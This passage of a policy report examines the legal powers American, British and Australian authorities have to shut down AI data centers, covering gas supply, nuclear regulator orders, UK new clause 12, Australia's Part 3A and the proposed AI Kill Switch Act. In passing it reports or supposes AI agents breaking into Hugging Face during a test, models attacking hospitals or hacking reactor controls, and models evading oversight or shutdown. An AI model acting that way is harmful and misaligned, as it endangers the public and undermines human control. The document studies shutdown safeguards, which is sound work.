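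These closures can last more than a year. El Paso Natural Gas's Line 2000 ruptured near Coolidge, Arizona, in August 2021, killing two people, and the damaged section did not return to service until February 2023. A campus with no other pipeline would have needed another source of power for a year and a half.

Congress added a broader emergency power in 2016, now in 49 U.S.C. 60117(p). The agency can impose restrictions on pipeline owners and operators without notice or a hearing if an unsafe condition or practice creates an imminent hazard. A hazard is imminent if it could cause death, severe injury, or substantial harm to health, property or the environment before ordinary proceedings finished. This power is useful when several companies have the same problem, such as a defective valve.

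The U.S. Code limits an emergency order to what is necessary to remove the hazard. The agency must also consider the effects on public health, the economy, national security and the reliability of customers' supplies, and must explain in writing why its other powers are not enough. If an operator asks for a review and the agency does not decide within 30 days, the order lapses unless the agency finds in writing that the hazard still exists.

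Under both provisions, the hazard has to come from the pipeline or its operation. If an AI system had broken into a pipeline's controls and was raising the pressure, the agency could order the operator to shut the line down. It could not do so merely because the gas powered a dangerous model. The agency's authority covers equipment used to transport gas or treat it along the way, so it probably does not extend to the turbines or to much of the piping on the customer's side of the meter. A fire official would usually have to deal with a leak there.

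### Shared lines and private wells

The layout of the pipes determines whether anyone can cut off a data center without harming other customers. If the campus has its own lateral, the pipeline company can close the valve where that lateral leaves the main line. Closing the main line would also cut off towns and other power plants downstream.

Homes are especially slow to reconnect. Once a local system loses pressure, technicians have to shut off the gas at each building, restore the pressure and relight the appliances. When about 7,000 customers in and around Newport, Rhode Island, lost gas in January 2019, restoring service took about a week. A sensible official would not risk cutting off homes to stop one plant, except perhaps in an extreme emergency. A campus with laterals from two pipelines would still have gas unless both companies closed their valves.

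A data center that owns its gas wells and the line from them does not need another company to deliver its gas. The Natural Gas Act generally exempts producing gas and gathering it from wells, so FERC has no service to regulate. The Texas curtailment rule would not apply either, unless the gas traveled through a utility's pipeline. Section 717z would work only if the gas could get from the field to a high-priority user in time.

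Section 8374 could still apply to most private gas. The 1978 act excludes gas that a user produces from a well with a maximum efficient output below 250 million Btu a day. The 500-megawatt plant would need more than 456 wells that small to run entirely on exempt gas. The act also excludes gas that is commercially unmarketable under Energy Department rules. That exclusion might help a data center that used gas a producer would otherwise burn off for lack of a pipeline.

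State oil and gas regulators can stop a private gas supply at the well. The Texas Railroad Commission, for example, can cancel a well's certificate of compliance if the operator breaks the commission's rules, and the operator then can't lawfully produce from that well. As with an air permit, the commission can do this only for a genuine violation and after giving notice. Closing one well might not stop the turbines if the field has dozens of others.

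### Britain and Ireland

In Britain, the Network Emergency Coordinator can declare a gas supply emergency, and gas network companies can then order customers to stop using gas, starting with the largest. The Energy Act 1976 gives ministers a broader power to regulate or prohibit the use of gas, oil or electricity in an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies, so they could restrict a self-powered data center whatever fuel it burned. In Ireland, Gas Networks Ireland manages gas emergencies and can also require large users to stop using gas. Irish data center developers turned to gas connections when they could not get enough grid power around Dublin. In July 2022 the Irish government said that islanded data centers running mainly on fossil fuels would not be in line with national policy. The statement concerned new development and did not order any site to close.

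## Nuclear regulators' power to order a reactor off

The federal government can order a reactor off more easily than any other power plant a data center might build. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, almost nobody may run a reactor in the United States without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The requirement depends on the nuclear fuel, not on where the electricity goes, so a reactor on an islanded campus would ordinarily need the same license as one that supplied a city.

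To stop a reactor quickly, the government has to make its operators shut it down, because a large reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings and cutting off its fuel supply would take too long. The government is well placed to do this because the NRC licenses each operator individually, can revoke those licenses, and stations inspectors at every operating commercial nuclear plant. Once the operators agree to comply, they can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting the control rods.

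States have much less authority over reactors than over gas turbines. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety, though states can block new plants for economic reasons. A governor who closed a reactor for fear of radiation would probably lose in court. If the governor closed it for fear of an AI model instead, the company would have a weaker argument that the order was a nuclear safety rule. A judge might still object to a state telling reactor operators when to shut down.

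### Orders that take effect immediately

The NRC's main tool is an order under 10 CFR 2.202, which can modify, suspend or revoke a license. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* allows the agency to act on a violation, on "potentially hazardous conditions" or on other facts it considers sufficient. The order normally leaves time for a hearing first, but it can take effect immediately if the NRC finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was willful. The commissioners do not have to sign it. For example, the NRC's executive director for operations issued the 1987 order that closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

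The owner then has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing, unless the order sets a different deadline. It can also ask the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, to lift the order's immediate effect. To do so, it must offer evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error." The NRC's staff have five days to respond and must persuade the officer that they have adequate evidence.

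The officer cannot pause the order while considering this request. Even a ruling for the owner has no effect until the commissioners act on it, so the reactor stays off until then. A ruling against the owner is final within the agency, and the owner can challenge it in a federal appeals court.

An NRC order can also last much longer than an EPA emergency order, which expires after 60 days unless the government sues. The NRC can keep a reactor off until the owner fixes the problem, without asking a judge for an injunction.

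Neighbors cannot bring a citizen suit like the NAACP's case in Southaven, because the Atomic Energy Act does not provide for one. They can petition the NRC to issue an order, but courts generally will not review a refusal.

### Revoking a license or taking over the plant

The Atomic Energy Act contains several stronger powers. The U.S. Code includes the provisions on revocation and its aftermath, as well as section 108, *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*.

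| Section of the Act | What must be true | What the NRC can do |
|---|---|---|
| 186(a) | A false statement in the application, a violation, or facts that would have justified refusing the license | Revoke the license |
| 186(c) | The case is of extreme importance to national defense and security or to public health and safety | Take the nuclear fuel, or enter and operate the plant, before the usual procedures |
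| 188 | The NRC has revoked the license, but the public or the government's nuclear production program needs the plant | Take possession and keep the plant running |
| 108 | Congress has declared a war or national emergency, and the step is necessary for the common defense and security | Suspend any license, take the fuel, or operate the plant |

Revocation is usually slower than an immediate order, so an official who only needed the reactor off would have little reason to start with it. Before revoking a license, the agency must normally give the owner written notice and a chance to comply, unless the violation is willful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

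Section 186(c) matters more if the owner refuses to obey. The NRC could send its own people into the plant, and its power to "operate" a reactor presumably includes shutting it down. The NRC would need operators who knew that particular design, and they could be hard to find for a new type of reactor. The government would also owe the owner compensation for using the plant. Taking the fuel quickly is less practical, because fuel fresh from a reactor is hot and intensely radioactive.

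Congress wrote section 188 so that the NRC could keep a plant running if a utility lost its license but its customers still needed the electricity. The NRC must first consult the agency that regulates the utility. An islanded campus has no outside customers and often no such agency, but the section might still apply if the military depended on the data center.

Section 108 is the broadest of these powers because it does not require a violation or any danger from the reactor. However, it applies only when "the Congress declares" a war or national emergency, so a president's own declaration would not be enough. Congress last declared war in 1942, but it can act quickly. In December 1941 it declared war on Japan within hours of the president's request. The NRC appears never to have suspended a license under this section.

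### Five reactors and a computer code, 1979

In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down or stay shut because of an error in the computer code that engineers had used to design their pipes. The code calculated the loads that an earthquake's horizontal and vertical shaking would put on each pipe, then added them with their plus and minus signs. If one load was 100 units and the other was minus 80, the code gave a total of 20. The usual method, which takes the square root of the sum of the squares, would have given about 128, so some pipes could have been much too weak.

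The problem emerged at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. Its owner explained the error to the NRC on March 8 and stopped the reactor the next day. From March 10 to 12, NRC staff checked calculations at Stone & Webster, the engineering firm that had designed the plant. On March 13 the agency issued orders for Beaver Valley, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and both reactors at Surry in Virginia.

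Denton (1979), who headed the NRC's reactor regulation office, found in the Surry orders that an earthquake could disable backup safety systems along with the main ones. He ordered Surry 1 to reach cold shutdown within 48 hours, meaning that the reactor has stopped and its cooling water is well below boiling point. Surry 2 was already off for repairs and Beaver Valley had also stopped, so the orders shut down at most three running reactors.

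No earthquake had happened, and the NRC put the yearly chance of one stronger than the plants' design limit at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. According to a June letter from the chairman of the NRC (1979), Stone & Webster's witnesses told Congress that the agency could have chosen milder measures, such as running the reactors at lower power or keeping an earthquake watch. The agency answered that a single earthquake could break the main cooling pipes and disable the emergency cooling meant for such a break.

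The NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* lists when each shutdown order ended. Maine Yankee's lasted 72 days, FitzPatrick's 154 days and Beaver Valley's about five months. Surry 1 got permission to run after 162 days. The list also shows that the agency had discretion over which plants to shut down, since it let many others that had used the faulty method keep running, usually where the error affected only a few pipes.

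The NRC used the power again in July 1983, when it ordered five reactors shut down within 30 days so that inspectors could look for cracked cooling pipes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*.

### Sleeping operators, 1987

The NRC issued the Peach Bottom order because of operators' conduct, not faulty equipment. On March 24, 1987, it received a tip that control room operators there were sleeping on duty, and by March 31 it had confirmed enough of the story to issue the order. Unit 3 had to shut down within 36 hours, and Unit 2 was already off for refueling.

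Investigators found that operators had been sleeping or not paying attention for at least five months, especially on the night shift. The NRC also concluded that managers had either known and tolerated this or should have known (*Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). The owner had to submit a detailed plan to fix the problem before it could request a restart.

The commissioners did not vote to lift the order until April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including plant changes, replacement electricity and its share of a $1.25 million fine. Based on Cleanview's estimate of AI revenue, a 100-megawatt data center would lose $2 billion or more if it had no other power for two years.

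This case is a useful precedent for a shutdown based on a company's behavior, because the NRC did not have to wait for an accident or show that equipment was broken. But the behavior took place in the reactor's control room and directly affected nuclear safety, which makes it quite different from misconduct in a neighboring data center.

The agency does not order a shutdown for every lapse. When security guards at Peach Bottom were later found sleeping, it ordered no shutdown and imposed no fine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. It issued a "white" finding in 2008, the second mildest of four levels.

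### Could misuse of the electricity qualify?

Suppose an AI model in a data center was attacking hospitals, while the reactor next door was running without faults and its owner had obeyed every rule. To order the reactor off, the NRC would have to connect the attack to one of its legal responsibilities, which are mainly to protect public health and safety and to promote the "common defense and security." The leading case on the meaning of the second phrase suggests that it does not cover a dangerous AI system, although the wording sounds broad enough to do so.

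Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected to two planned reactors at Turkey Point, Florida, because they had no special protection against an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, refused to consider the danger, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (McGowan, 1968). The court concluded that Congress used "common defense and security" to mean such things as saving enough nuclear material for the military, preventing theft, and keeping materials and secrets from disloyal people. Congress used "health and safety" to mean protection from industrial accidents, the court found. Neither meaning covers what a customer does with the electricity.

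The ruling leaves the question partly open, because it allowed the agency to read its powers narrowly but did not require it to. McGowan also called the agency's freedom under the Act "virtually unique." Government lawyers could add that section 161 of the Act lets the NRC regulate the use of nuclear material to minimize danger to life or property. The owner would answer that this means danger from the material itself. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges also give less weight to an agency's reading of its statute. The owner would probably win unless the government could show some danger to the reactor or its fuel.

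The NRC can close a reactor for a reason unrelated to radiation if Congress has provided one. NRC's *Order Prohibiting Operation of Aerotest Radiography and Research Reactor* (2013) barred a small California reactor from running because its parent company, Autoliv, was based in Sweden, and the Atomic Energy Act prohibited foreign control of such reactors. Autoliv had bought the reactor in 2000 and stopped routine operation in 2010, so the order was not a response to an emergency. Congress relaxed the prohibition in 2024 for owners from many allied countries. It has not given the NRC a similar rule about dangerous uses of electricity.

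An AI system could, however, create a nuclear safety problem, most clearly by breaking into the reactor's control system. Sudden changes in the data center's demand could also be a problem, particularly on an islanded campus with no grid to absorb them. If 500 megawatts of computers switched off in seconds, the reactor would have to reduce its output or get rid of the excess steam, and repeated emergency shutdowns could justify an order.

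The owner's competence might be another argument for a shutdown. McGowan wrote that an applicant must show its plant is secure against its own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity." If an AI company that ran its own reactor lost control of a model, the NRC could reasonably ask whether the reactor's computers were secure. The argument would be much weaker if a separate nuclear company held the license. In any of these situations, the NRC would have to let the reactor restart once its owner had fixed the nuclear problem, even if the AI model was still dangerous.

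An official might also look for an unrelated violation to justify a shutdown, as with an air permit. But the NRC responded mildly to the sleeping guards, which suggests that a small lapse would not normally lead to a shutdown. The owner could cite that response to argue that the agency was punishing it for something else.

### Reactors without an NRC license

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed several executive orders to speed up nuclear power, partly by letting the Energy Department and the military authorize more reactors themselves. One required the department to create a pilot program for test reactors outside its national laboratories. Another required the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028, and the Energy Secretary to support privately funded reactors for AI data centers on the department's land.

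Under the Atomic Energy Act, a company does not need a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) license to run a reactor under contract with the Energy Department and on its behalf, and the Defense Department does not need one for a reactor it acquires for military purposes. The NRC would have no license to suspend at such a plant, and its rule on orders covers only people under its jurisdiction.

The Energy Secretary could stop a reactor in the department's program by issuing a Compliance Order under 10 CFR part 820. The Secretary can order work to stop over an actual or potential violation of nuclear safety rules, the Atomic Energy Act or a contract, according to the copy of the department's nuclear safety requirements in Lexaris, a legal database. The order normally takes effect immediately. The company can ask the Secretary to withdraw it, but the request does not pause the order.

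That lets the official act about as fast as the NRC, but the same official is also responsible for getting reactors built. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A company might argue that part 820 does not apply because its reactor is a private business and not a department activity. That defense would be risky, since the reactor avoids NRC licensing only if it operates on the department's behalf.

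The department might have more freedom to stop the reactor as a landlord or contract partner than as a safety regulator. A lease or contract could let it do so for reasons unrelated to radiation, including the behavior of an AI model. Its power at a particular site would depend on the terms the company had signed.

If soldiers ran a military reactor, the president or a senior commander could order them to shut it down without a hearing. If a contractor ran it, the Defense Department would presumably have to rely on the contract and the department's own safety rules. The military would have these powers even if the reactor supplied a privately owned data center, but a commander who depended on the data center's AI models might be reluctant to order a shutdown.

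Neither exception works well for an ordinary commercial power plant. The 1974 law requires an NRC license for an Energy Department demonstration reactor if it is part of a utility's system or if its purpose is to show that the design is suitable for commercial use. A reactor selling power to an AI company for profit could easily look like such a demonstration. If a court ruled that it was one, the plant would be running illegally and the Attorney General could seek an injunction. The Attorney General is unlikely to do so while the administration that approved the reactor is in office.

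A rule that the NRC finalized on October 22, 2026, makes it easier to get a commercial license for a reactor design already demonstrated through the Energy Department or the military. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026), companies can use data from those demonstrations in their applications, but they must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Once a company has a commercial license, the NRC can order its reactor to shut down, as it can with any other reactor it licenses.

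### Data center projects

The clearest example of a data center beside a working reactor is an Amazon campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's two reactors date from the 1980s and have NRC licenses. The campus was designed to take power directly from the plant, but in June 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, agreed to deliver the power through the grid instead.

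Newer projects that need NRC licenses are further from supplying a campus. Fermi America applied in 2025 to build four large Westinghouse reactors but does not have permits for them yet. Google has agreed to support Hermes 2, a 50-megawatt reactor planned in Tennessee that already has an NRC construction permit. Hermes 2 will feed the public grid, so Google's data centers will not depend on that one reactor.

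The Energy Department chose 11 projects for its pilot program in August 2025. Aalo-X, a 10-megawatt reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, has the closest connection to data centers, as its developer, Aalo Atomics, also plans an experimental data center there. The Army's program is for powering military bases, and no commercial data center appears to run on a reactor from either program yet.

Even a successful order against a reactor might leave the computers on. Fermi's gas turbines, for example, could keep running if the NRC shut every reactor on the campus. At Susquehanna, the grid could replace the lost power if it had enough to spare.

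Officials also could not safely cut all electricity to the site. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full thermal output, and many designs need electric pumps to remove it. The plant's backup generators and its own grid supply would have to stay available while someone separately disconnected the data center.

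## Laws aimed at the data center instead of its power supply

A government can also order a data center's owner to stop the computers, regardless of whether their electricity comes from the grid, a gas turbine, a reactor or emergency diesel generators. A power plant with a grid connection could keep running and supply other customers. Few governments have a law written for this, and Australia's comes closest. The British government has declined to adopt one, and the main American proposal is a bill that Congress has not passed.

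### New clause 12

The British proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends the country's cybersecurity rules to businesses including large data centers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with the backing of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives. In a June 2 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel said most people would be surprised to learn that Britain had "no big red button" for a dangerous data center.

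Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the UK government make emergency regulations that requisition property or prohibit activities, if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. No government has used Part 2, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. It does not require anyone to prepare for a shutdown.

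The text in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would not have created a button immediately either. It would have let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system there. To use them, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

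1. at least one relevant computer network had suffered a security or operational compromise;
2. an AI system "used or deployed" by a data center had caused or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting on its own;
3. the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The harm could be in the future, but the compromise had to exist already, so a laboratory test showing that a model could attack a power grid would not have been enough.

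The phrase "used or deployed" narrowed the clause further, to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. Sobel said the power would also deal with the development of superintelligent AI in British data centers, and ControlAI's chief executive made a similar argument, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The text does not support that claim for models that have not been released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. If an unreleased model did the same from a British data center, a minister would have trouble relying on the clause, however serious the damage.

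### Equipment, drills and entry

Under most of the older laws, an official would be ordering a shutdown that the owner had never planned for. New clause 12 would have changed this by requiring regulations that made data centers training or running AI systems install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown direction, keep a secure channel for receiving one, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Planning authorities would have had to consider government guidance on using their own powers to help, so a council might have required the equipment before approving a new site.

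Breaking these requirements would have been a crime. If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that someone had committed the offense, was committing it or might be about to, the regulations could have allowed officials to close the premises and turn off the systems themselves, even if the owner refused to comply. The clause did not expressly mention forced entry, so the regulations would have had to specify whether it was allowed.

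The clause also did not expressly make it a crime to ignore a shutdown direction, since the offense covered only the preparation and restart requirements. Ministers could probably have fixed this by making it a requirement to obey such a direction.

The Secretary of State would have had to send Parliament a report with reasons within seven days of giving a direction, and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials had closed a site or turned systems off themselves, the operator would have received written reasons as soon as practicable and could have gone to the High Court. The court could have confirmed, changed or canceled the requirements, or ordered compensation.

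Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who supported the clause, told the Commons that any operator served with a direction would have an immediate right to High Court review (Hansard (2026)). But the text attached that right only to the powers of direct action. An operator that obeyed a direction would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which damages are rare. A company that cooperated could therefore have had a weaker claim to compensation than one that left officials to carry out the direction themselves.

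### The government's answer

Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the bill in the Commons, replied on June 16 that it already contained a suitable power. That power lets the Secretary of State direct a regulated business if an actual or threatened compromise of its network creates a national security risk. According to Hansard, Narayan said a direction could require a business to "cease using and isolate an AI model." The Commons passed the bill that day without voting on new clause 12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three amendments as going to a vote, and new clause 12 is not among them.

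In some cases, these directions could be used to shut down machines at a data center. Large data centers are among the businesses that the bill regulates. If an AI agent had taken over a data center's own machines, the compromised network would belong to the data center, and the minister could presumably order the operator to isolate the machines or switch them off.

The power is harder to apply if the data center is working normally and a model inside it is attacking a hospital, because the compromised network is the hospital's. The minister could tell the hospital to cut its connection to the model, but this would not stop the attack at its source. Government lawyers could argue that a data center running an uncontrollable model also has a compromised network. A court might accept that in a real emergency, but new clause 12 would have removed the doubt, because it covered a compromise of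 any relevant network.

The wording had already caused some concern in committee, where the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick proposed in February adding an express power to make companies "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities" (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026)). The directions also lack the clause's requirements for drills and equipment. An operator can always turn off its own machines, but it will do so faster and with less damage to other customers if it has practiced.

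### The House of Lords

Two members of the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones and Beeban Kidron, brought the clause back in the summer with several changes. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), covered a compromise caused by any AI system operating from a data center, including one its developer had not released. That would have fixed the main gap in Sobel's text. Their version also applied to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, as well as to data center operators, and set a maximum prison sentence of two years.

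The new version had a drafting error that would have been easy to correct. The peers had added a subsection without updating the cross-references, so the duty to give an operator written reasons referred to the prison terms instead of the shutdown powers.

Kidron also proposed banning the release of certain AI products until their makers had shown that the products could not cross a set of "red lines," one of which was evading human oversight or shutdown. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would have had to approve each product. This approach is meant to prevent the emergency, but it depends on proving through tests that a model lacks an ability, which is much harder than showing that it has one.

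The Lords committee sat on September 1 and 3, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By September 4 it had passed the point where the last-resort clause would go, since UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) begins at clause 37. A Grand Committee does not vote, so any objection defeats an amendment, and the government refused to accept the shutdown amendments. As of early September, the bill still had to finish its committee stage and go through two more stages in the Lords. Supporters can try again to add the clause at the first of these, the report stage, when peers can vote.

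### Australia's Part 3A

Australia has a law that could support a shutdown order. Part 3A of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament added in 2021, applies to 11 sectors, including energy and data storage and processing. The minister for home affairs can authorize an "action direction," which requires a company to do, or stop doing, a specific thing. The wording is broad enough to include shutting down a data center, though the act does not mention it.

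The minister must first be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it has affected or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset. There must also be a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defense or national security.

The act allows a direction only if no other federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response, and the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. A company that quickly shut down a dangerous model would therefore not normally receive a direction.

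A direction must be proportionate and technically feasible. The minister normally has to consult the company before authorizing one, but can skip this if the delay would undermine the response. An authorization lasts up to 20 days, and disobeying a direction can lead to two years in prison. Australia's main judicial review statute does not cover these decisions, so a company challenging one would have to use the courts' more limited constitutional jurisdiction.

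If a direction would not work, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to intervene, provided the prime minister and the defense minister both agree. The agency's staff can then change how computers operate, disconnect them from a network or remove them from the building. Unlike most of the American emergency powers, the law names people with the right skills to take over if an owner refuses.

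Part 3A also deals with a model that attacks someone else better than the British directions do, because the company that receives the order does not have to own the asset under attack. If a model in a data center were attacking a power grid, the minister could direct the data center's operator, provided the site belonged to one of the 11 sectors. Most commercial data centers would qualify, but a company that used a campus only to train its own models might argue that it was not providing a data service to anyone.

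The powers originally covered only cybersecurity incidents. Amendments that took effect in December 2024 extended directions to other serious incidents, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. An AI accident that harmed a critical asset could therefore qualify even if it was not a cyberattack, though the Signals Directorate can still intervene only in a cybersecurity incident. The government does not appear to have issued an action direction, so it is unclear how quickly these conditions could be met.

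### American state laws

Three American states have laws regulating developers of the most advanced AI models, but none of these laws appears to let an official order the shutdown of a model or data center. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

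A governor could learn about a dangerous model within hours or days from a report under one of these laws, but would need a different law, such as the state's disaster statute, to stop it. In California, a developer that broke a promise in its safety framework to halt a model in certain circumstances could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty would not shut the model down.

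In 2024, California came close to requiring AI developers to be able to shut down their models. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

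SB 1047 had a separate rule for data centers. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a model of this size, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to be able to promptly shut down the machines the customer was using. The operator could then have stopped a model even if its developer refused. But the bill did not let an agency order a shutdown on its own authority. The attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

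A court could still restrict a model under more general laws. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In civil cases like this, judges can often order a company to change its conduct as well as pay. A judge could in principle require OpenAI to isolate its tests better or to stop running certain agents. Closing a data center would be a much more drastic remedy, and the state would have to explain why nothing less would protect the public.

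### Bills in Congress

The attack on Hugging Face also led to the first serious federal proposal for authority to order shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would have to report incidents to the government and build the technical means to comply with orders. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add these provisions to the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

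The bill applies to models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets a maximum fine of $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). That is about 160 times the daily maximum for a Clean Air Act violation. By Cleanview's revenue estimates, a 600-megawatt data center campus earns less than $20 million a day, so its owner would lose money by ignoring an order. A gigawatt campus earns roughly $27 million to $33 million a day, so its owner could still make money by ignoring one.

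The bill targets a model's developer instead of a building. A single order could therefore stop every copy the developer controls, on every campus, regardless of how each campus gets its electricity. But the developer's staff would have to carry out the order, and it would not stop copies that other people run from downloaded files.

James also notes an exemption for incidents during red-teaming, or deliberately testing a model for weaknesses or dangerous behavior. The exemption makes sense for an alarming result inside a sealed test, since companies should not be afraid to look for problems. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers the incident that inspired the bill, depending on how the final text defines red-teaming. Congress could prevent this by limiting the exemption to tests that harm nobody outside the company.

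Lieu will be the next chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). That leaves about a month, after which supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The other federal proposal would restrict new data centers without shutting down any that are already running. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, alongside Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would ban "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects" until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the text quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.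 If a completed campus were recent enough to count as a "new" project, the ban on upgrading might prevent its owner from adding turbines or chips.

The executive branch has already shown that it can restrict a model without a law like Lieu's. Ward told the Commons in June that the Trump administration had used an export control directive to cut off access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, outside the United States. In the Lords the same day, a member said that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Almost none of the powers over electricity or fuel work that quickly. However, export law controls who may receive a technology, so it probably would not support an order to stop a model from running inside the United States.

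### Arguments for and against

The best reason for such a law is that an official who wants to stop a dangerous AI system should not first have to find an air violation or an unsafe pipeline. The law could specify the actual danger, and a judge could then check whether that danger existed. It could also require companies to prepare for a shutdown. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says no law currently guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

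Critics worry that a government would abuse the power. Charles (2026) writes in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* that Lieu's bill would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim." The number of formal orders would understate this risk, because an official could privately threaten to slow down a company's main product to win an unrelated dispute. If the company gave in, there would be no order for Parliament or Congress to debate or for a court to review.

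A narrow trigger, a public report within days, and review by a judge would each reduce this risk. New clause 12 had all three, but the judge would have reviewed the shutdown only afterward. Congress or Parliament could require a judge's approval first, at least when there is time. The overnight order in the Birmingham smog case suggests that getting approval need not take long.

A shutdown could also hurt people unconnected to the danger, because hospitals, banks and government departments rent computing in the same buildings as AI companies. Amazon and Microsoft together have 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market, according to figures the MP Chi Onwurah gave in the debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Closing one of their larger sites could cause some of the disruption the order was meant to prevent.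 Even an order against a single model would affect businesses that had built their services on it, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

This is a good argument for making the order as narrow as possible. An operator can usually stop one customer's machines without closing the building, and Lieu's bill would allow the government to slow a model instead of stopping it. New clause 12 let ministers shut down either the AI system or the whole data center, but did not require them to try the smaller step first or consider the effect on other customers. SB 1047 was better in this respect because it required developers to consider critical infrastructure before an emergency.

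Companies could also respond by moving their computing abroad. A British minister could close a data center near London, but could not shut down a copy of the same model in Virginia, even if it was attacking British hospitals over the internet. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports a kill switch but says it "only solves half the problem" because Britain depends so heavily on foreign technology companies (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Lords version could have applied to a foreign company that offered its AI in Britain, but an order would have been hard to enforce against a company with no staff or equipment there.

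The requirements seem unlikely to drive many companies away. Ward argued that the switches would cost little compared with the losses from a major cyberattack, and their cost would also be small compared with that of a large campus. Companies have more reason to leave if they fear an unpredictable shutdown, so a clear trigger and a right to compensation could help keep them in the country. A developer could not avoid a U.S. federal law by moving to another state.

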